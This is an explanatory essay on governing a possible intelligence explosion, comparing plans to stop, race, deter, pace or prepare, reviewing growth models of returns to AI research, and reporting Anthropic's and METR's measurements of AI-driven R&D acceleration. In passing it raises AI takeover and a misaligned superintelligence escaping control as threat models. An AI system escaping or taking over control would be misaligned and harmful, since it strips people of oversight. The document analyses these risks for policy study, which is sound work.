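Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as a country whose project someone else destroys, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't persuade a rival to stop, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection, pushes it toward less dangerous methods, and reveals the rival's intentions if it refuses to negotiate.

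The history of Iran's nuclear program supports part of that answer. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued, and in 2015 it accepted inspections and limits in a deal that the United States left three years later. Sabotage delayed the program, and the delay was useful mainly because diplomats used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to agree, because they hope deterrence will develop into a system of verified agreements. Deterrence would then be a way to reach something like the treaty that MIRI wants, which also allows attacks as a last resort.

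### A coordinated slowdown

Anthropic has become the most prominent company to argue for slowing down. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people still choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors. They think current trends are heading toward the second, and they worry about the third because small faults in today's models could grow as each system builds the next.

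They propose that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and public institutions can catch up. Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic's promise is narrower. The company expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier do the same and everyone can verify it.

Such an agreement would need several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to decide in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for nuclear missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other uses. A company that secretly continued might take the lead. Favaro and Clark point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles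 as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but they add that the world took decades to build the necessary trust and "we don't have that long".

This plan is attractive because it requires people to agree on less than a ban does. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably be safe can still want an extra year to test it. If the evidence improves, companies can continue, and if it gets worse, the means of stopping will already exist.

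Only five months earlier, Amodei had been much more skeptical. The title of his January essay comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in one country, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might turn hostile, sell its help to terrorists, serve a dictator, put everyone else out of work, or change the world too fast for people to adapt.

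Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could make them stop. He wanted democracies to deny those countries advanced chips and chip-making machines, which would give democracies a lead of perhaps a few years. They could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He proposed starting with laws requiring companies to disclose risks, and adding stricter rules if evidence of danger grew.

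This plan is much like Aschenbrenner's, since both depend on staying ahead of China and using the lead to be careful. Scher and colleagues classify an earlier essay by Amodei as a plan to race while slowing opponents. The two plans differ in how much of the lead they would give up, and Amodei has gradually become willing to give up more. By November 2026 he was arguing for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote there that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and is not a fixed probability like a roll of the dice.

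Critics find it hard to reconcile these warnings with Anthropic's behavior. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that, days before its June proposal, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told him the proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down" and put the chance of any slowdown at zero. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had also reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations.

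Anthropic argues in its defense that if it alone stopped, another company would take the lead and nothing else would change. This is plausible, but every company in the race can make the same argument, and it could justify almost any amount of development. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it accepts disadvantages that its rivals don't.

On November 30, Anthropic accepted some limits on its AI development. It paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause costs Anthropic sales, but by itself it doesn't stop the company from using a new model in its own research. To limit that use, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could become longer, according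 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

A fixed two-week wait is a small delay at today's pace, but it matters more as progress speeds up. If every doubling of software performance in Chan and colleagues' calculation required a new model, and each model had to wait 14 days, the nine doublings would take about 21 months instead of 17. The ninth doubling would take about four weeks instead of two.

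A fixed wait also removes the finite-time singularity from the model, because at most 26 doublings can fit into a year, though these would still multiply performance by 67 million. The wait would have to be much longer to give people control over a real intelligence explosion. The rule also binds only one company, which can change it at any time. Governments could make it much stronger by requiring the same wait of every frontier developer and letting outside inspectors decide when it ends.

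### Preparation for a century in a decade

The other plans focus on whether superintelligence arrives and who controls it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what else would happen. They think AI that can do research might produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, even if people keep it under control.

That would be hard to manage because people would still need to sleep, argue and hold elections at the usual rate while technology accelerated. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima six and a half years later. At ten times the speed, the gap would have been less than eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, which gave President Kennedy time to reject his advisers' early proposals for an air strike. At ten times the speed, he would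 have had about 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting problems "grand challenges". AI takeover is one of them, but there are many others:

- A small group might use AI to seize power, or to fix its own values in place permanently.
- New weapons might include engineered diseases, swarms of drones and inventions that nobody has yet imagined.
- States and companies might rush to claim resources in space.
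- Some AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the law would have to decide what rights they have.
- AI might make it easier for people to find the truth, or much harder.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. For example, a group might use fairly ordinary AI to organize a coup well before anyone has a superintelligent adviser to help prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that these problems can wait because people will either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and then ask the AI to solve whatever remains.

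Some opportunities will also disappear early. Countries may find it fairly easy to agree on how to share resources in space while nobody knows who will be able to reach them. Once one country has the best rockets and robots, it will have much less reason to share. A legislature could set rules for the treatment of digital minds more easily before companies own billions of them. Officials can also get help from AI sooner if they are given good tools early and taught to judge the advice.

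Preparation has a practical advantage over most of the other plans because a country can begin by itself, without a treaty or a threat. Much of the work overlaps with the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend and with some of Chan and colleagues' September proposals. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and try to settle questions, such as property rights in space, that may not be urgent unless an intelligence explosion comes.

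Scher and colleagues think that defensive preparations would not be enough. They expect superintelligence to make possible at least one new catastrophic weapon that is too difficult to defend against, and they don't think any amount of resilience would protect people from a misaligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse can answer that a successful ban or an aligned AI would leave most of the other challenges they describe unsolved. Both sides are right, which is a reason to combine preparation with some way of slowing AI development. People could use the extra time from a pause to prepare.

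A ban, stable deterrence and a coordinated slowdown would all need reliable ways to find advanced chips and check what they are used for. Governments could start developing those methods before choosing among the three. A race is the hardest plan to combine with the others, because a country trying to win in secret would not want inspectors in its data centers.

| Plan | What it assumes | What governments would do | Main weakness |
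|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, and an explosion would leave little time to correct mistakes | Limit training, track chips, restrict research and enforce the rules worldwide | The United States and China must both agree, and limits on training don't control research by existing models |
| Race | An explosion will give the leader decisive power, and the leader can control the result | Fund and protect a national effort to reach superintelligence first | Rivals may steal or attack the project, and the lead may be too short to spend on safety |
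| Deter | Rivals will fear an explosion and have enough time to interrupt it | Spy on projects, threaten sabotage in stages and negotiate inspections | An explosion inside existing data centers may be hard to recognize, and false alarms could start a conflict |
| Pace | An explosion is plausible, but developers can still slow it together | Require disclosure, control chip exports and verify a shared slowdown | It relies on companies and states that gain by continuing |
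| Prepare | Decades of change may arrive in a few years even if people control AI | Settle early questions about power, weapons, space and digital minds, and improve decision-making | It offers little protection if a superintelligence escapes control |

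## Whether AI research can feed on itself: the growth models

Governments would have less time to carry out any of these plans if AI research kept speeding up once AI systems did it. In growth models, the expanding automated workforce speeds up research, while the rising difficulty of discoveries slows it down. In the simplest models, whether research keeps speeding up depends on r, the returns to research.

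### The basic model

Let A be software performance and R all the research effort so far, and suppose that A = R^r in suitable units. Each doubling of effort then doubles performance r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of those chips each month, so new effort arrives in proportion to A:

dR/dt = cR^r

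The constant c sets the initial speed. If r is exactly 1, this is the equation for compound interest, and performance grows exponentially. If r is above 1, R grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)^(1/(r − 1)) and reaches a finite-time singularity at date T. If r is below 1, performance keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Meanwhile, effort arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go like this:

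| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 29 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. At r = 2, the curve reaches infinity less than three weeks after the tenth doubling. At r = 1.2, it reaches infinity in month 55. But the curves are close together at first. Three doublings take 16 months at r = 1.2 and 22 months at r = 0.8, so an outside observer might need more than a year to tell an explosion from a slowdown.

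Even if progress slowed over time, it could still be fast enough to cause trouble. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that full automation might quickly cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

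Physical limits must eventually bring r down to zero, whatever its starting value, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much useful work. Nobody knows how far away that point is. In its study of feedback loops, Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, before reaching those limits. Even if that estimate is far too high, software could still improve a great deal before growth levels off.

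### Estimates of r

AI has never done all of its own research, so every estimate of r is based on research done by humans. Researchers usually divide the growth rate of software performance by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems has become about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought's Eth and Davidson put little trust in that figure, because programmers and graduates are a poor measure of the people who work on algorithms.

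The best-documented case is image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this decline with the growing number of researchers in the field and got an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning games from limited data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

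Most of these figures leave out new abilities and later improvements to a trained model. Eth and Davidson think including either might double r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, since growing hardware may have helped produce the past gains. These adjustments are judgments, and they are large enough to move r across the threshold.

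Forethought's study of feedback loops uses a central value of 1.2, from 2025 work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

Most of this research measures the cost of training a model, but the cost of running one matters more for an intelligence explosion because it determines how many automated researchers can run on the available chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the falling cost of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Combining that trend with three estimates from training gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which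 gives an r of 1.07.

| Source | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | Several fields, with chips fixed | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

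Most of the central values are above 1, but the estimates are not independent, because they rely heavily on the same Epoch AI data. They also depend on a yearly efficiency gain that nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of this gain ranging from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to 10 times a year, for all software improvements combined. Assuming the same growth in staff, those two figures would give r values of about 0.5 and 2.7 respectively.

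Human research may also be a misleading guide to automated research. The example of Ava the engineer suggests that copies of one AI system don't become less talented as their number grows. If so, r could be higher for automated research.

### Whether experiments need more chips

In the basic model, researchers are the only input to research, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but could run only as many experiments as before, most of the new ideas would go untested.

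How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and chips, the measure that Nordhaus applied to the whole economy. If it is above 1, enough research labor can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research however much labor is added.

According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, r above 1. If it is below 1, better software would have to make further improvements so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If they are right, an elasticity below 1 would rule out a software intelligence explosion almost regardless of r.

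They estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper during those years while salaries rose. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, they can presumably substitute computing power for employees.

When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, so chips and researchers looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size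 experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper.

Full-size experiments are the right thing to count if lessons from small models don't carry over to large ones, but the data for that version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the calculation, which pushes the elasticity toward zero. The version with raw computing power has better data but leaves out the growing size of experiments, so the study doesn't settle the question. It also has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

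Forethought's Eth and Davidson give several reasons why automated researchers might get around a shortage of chips. These systems could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and learn more from each result. They could also work on prompts and software tools, which need little computing power to test. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

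They also point out that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage doesn't change the outcome. A company that can learn from tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand tests instead of one, but then it reaches a new limit. To keep the loop going, AI would have to get steadily better at learning from small tests. If each generation needed tests only half as large as the last, the number of useful experiments would double with each generation, without any new chips. Catching bugs can't provide continuing gains like this, because once an experiment has no bugs, there are none left to remove.

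A new algorithm might not be useful without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm does nothing until the company has enough computing power to benefit from it. A software loop on fixed chips would then stop once it had used up the improvements that work at current model sizes. This objection is separate from the shortage of experiments, and better-designed experiments would not answer it.

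The length of training runs is easier to deal with. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of the gain to finish the next run in a third of the time, and the rest to give the new model ten times as much effective training. Runs could get shorter with each generation, so training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

### Better chips and more chips

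If the software loop faded for lack of chips, AI might still speed up progress by designing better chips or building more of them. Forethought estimates how likely progress would be to keep accelerating if AI did all the work in each loop and no war or regulation got in the way:

| Work that AI has taken over | Chance of acceleration | Extra room before physical limits | Places likely to be most involved |
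|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 10¹³ times | United States |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | A further 10⁶ times | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% | A further 10⁵ times, and 10⁹ times more using solar energy from space | Perhaps also China and the Gulf states |

The high figure for chip technology is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad pointed out that keeping Moore's Law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but that is only about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. That is roughly five doublings of performance for each doubling of research, so r for chips was about 5.

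Chip designers may not be able to keep this up, given the physical limits on transistors that Thorstad described. Producing more chips doesn't depend on such discoveries. If robots could build chip factories, mines and more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would speed up this growth, while scarce raw materials would slow it.

These loops would also be slower to start. Chip companies would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, and a new factory takes several years to build. If only the hardware loops were strong enough to accelerate, the world would therefore have more warning. More countries would also have a say, because no single country controls the whole supply chain.

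### Tasks that only people can do

The models described so far assume that AI does all the research. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied economies in which machines take over some tasks but not others. Their work builds on an effect named after William Baumol. As machines make some activities cheap, the activities that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast the economy grows. This is the bottleneck that Thorstad described, and it limits output less as AI takes over more of the work. Automating 99% instead of 90% raises the maximum output from ten times today's level to a hundred times.

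An explosion could still happen before AI did every task, as long as the share left to people kept shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli builds a model of AI research around this possibility. In the basic model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one, so enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. AI becomes more efficient when the same chips produce more work on tasks it can already do, and more capable when it can do new tasks.

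Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the outcome depends on the lower of the two.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Judging by how long METR's own tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Slightly less than half of the growth comes from software, and the rest from extra computing power. With these figures, the capability version of r is about 3.5, far above the efficiency version's 1.07.

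Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

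Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out limits on chips for training and experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's objection could still apply to every successful run. The high figure for capability also assumes that long tasks are the hard ones. A system that can write software for a week might still fail to choose a good research question, which may take a person an hour.

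### From AI companies to the whole economy

A growing economy can pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological ones. Progress in software research, chip research and general research each contributes to the others, and higher output pays for more of all three.

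In the January draft, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the loops add up to more than 1. With their estimates, the condition is roughly

P + S + 5H + 0.53G > 1

where the letters are the shares of tasks that AI does in producing goods (P), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (G). Software research has a weight of about 1 and chip research a weight of 5, because those are their estimates of r. If AI worked only on software, it would have to do essentially all of the tasks. If it worked only on chip research, 20% would be enough. If it did the same share everywhere, the threshold would be only 13%. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would already have doubled.

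These thresholds are very low for two reasons. First, the weight of 5 assumes that chips will keep improving as they did for the past half century. With a weight of 1, the common threshold would rise from 13% to about 28%. Second, the draft assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so its condition leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues admit that this assumption can fail, since a factory with unlimited left shoes still can't sell more pairs than it has right shoes.

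The version they published in April addresses this problem, and they conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In a simulation based on recent trends, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. On the January figures, that combination adds up to about 1.3, which is not far above the threshold. Almost all of that total comes from software, where the true r could easily be below 1.

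Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed research on this subject, put more weight on automating production than on automating research. They find that economic growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger economy.

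### How strong the loop is today

A company doesn't have to wait for full automation to find out whether its own loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, multiply three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency improves when research effort rises;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

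If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues take the first quantity, r, to be about 1. They get the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes those engineers four times as productive, as some of them reported for a later model, the gain is about 9% per point. For the gain to average 15% per point, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research.

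This result is compatible with an r above 1, because the basic model describes research after AI has taken it over completely. While people still do much of the work, better AI adds less to the total. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the effect of the most recent ones.

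The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the resources, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that part came to need no resources at all, overall efficiency would only double, and further gains would have to come from the other part. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts and think progress is most likely to accelerate first in coding, mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check.

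## What measurements inside AI companies show

The growth models do not show how much AI already speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic has published some figures about its own work, and in the second half of 2026 it let outside evaluators examine records it keeps private.

### Anthropic's own figures

The best-known figures are about code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of its merged code and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to an October securities filing, Claude's share had passed 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

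If the two multiples measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, far more than any estimate of how much research sped up. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody outside the company had audited the June figures.

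In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's overall research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work. The project records they read may omit an important decision that a person made in a meeting, and the models might give too much credit to work like their own.

The 26% is also a share of work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did its share instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

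Anthropic has better evidence on narrow tasks. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. They show that Claude has become much better than people at improving something when a computer can measure the result.

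### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled how eight times as much code would affect research productivity (Kwa, 2026). In the simplest version of the model, researchers used to spend half of their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

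The answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because researchers shift their time to whatever helps most. These are the model's results for three values of the elasticity of substitution:

| Elasticity | How much faster coding became | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
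| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

In the first row, extra code is not much use without extra thinking, so researchers spend most of their saved time thinking. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have to code 23 times as fast.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 cuts the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4 and the gain in research to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code was barely useful, the gain falls to about 1.5. Kwa still thinks the gain was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. The same square root would turn the later figure of 45 into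 a gain of nearly seven, but such a sudden jump in output makes it more likely that much of the new code had little value.

Staff give higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if all its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood considers that very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

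People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In the same METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer models are much better, but the trial shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

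### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then got access to better evidence when a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

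Most of the team, but not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can say clearly whether the model succeeded. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores on the index rose before and after October 2025:

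| Calculation | Speed after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. But the 95% interval overstates how certain this result is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row also includes different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide.

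METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration was not real, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the acceleration look larger than it was. If Anthropic's progress in that period was 20% below its normal rate, the real acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

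The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The internal models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Anthropic's staff also had access to them before outsiders knew how good they were.

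### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

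One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI mostly helps human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described "signs of life".

Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling what each researcher can do. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

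1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as they used to.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of experiments doesn't change, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast, since the gain has to be squared.
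3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after some months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match is weak support, because staff voted with emoji, people overestimate such gains, and the second step is very sensitive to its assumption. If researchers counted for 55% instead of 50%, doubling algorithmic progress would need a 3.5-fold gain instead of a 4-fold one, and tripling it would need a 7.4-fold gain instead of a 9-fold one. Still, a company where AI doubles the pace of progress must be getting several times as much out of each researcher.

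### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table listing what it couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the listed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside researchers would need this material to estimate r, the returns to research, for a company that already uses AI heavily.

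Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's wish to keep its techniques from rivals is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy. The withheld evidence might not be conclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

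METR assessed only one company. Mowshowitz thinks the result is consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own research, but METR's figures can't show how much AI speeds up work there.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets it when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

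In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa writes, however, that the private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described exceeding two as "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

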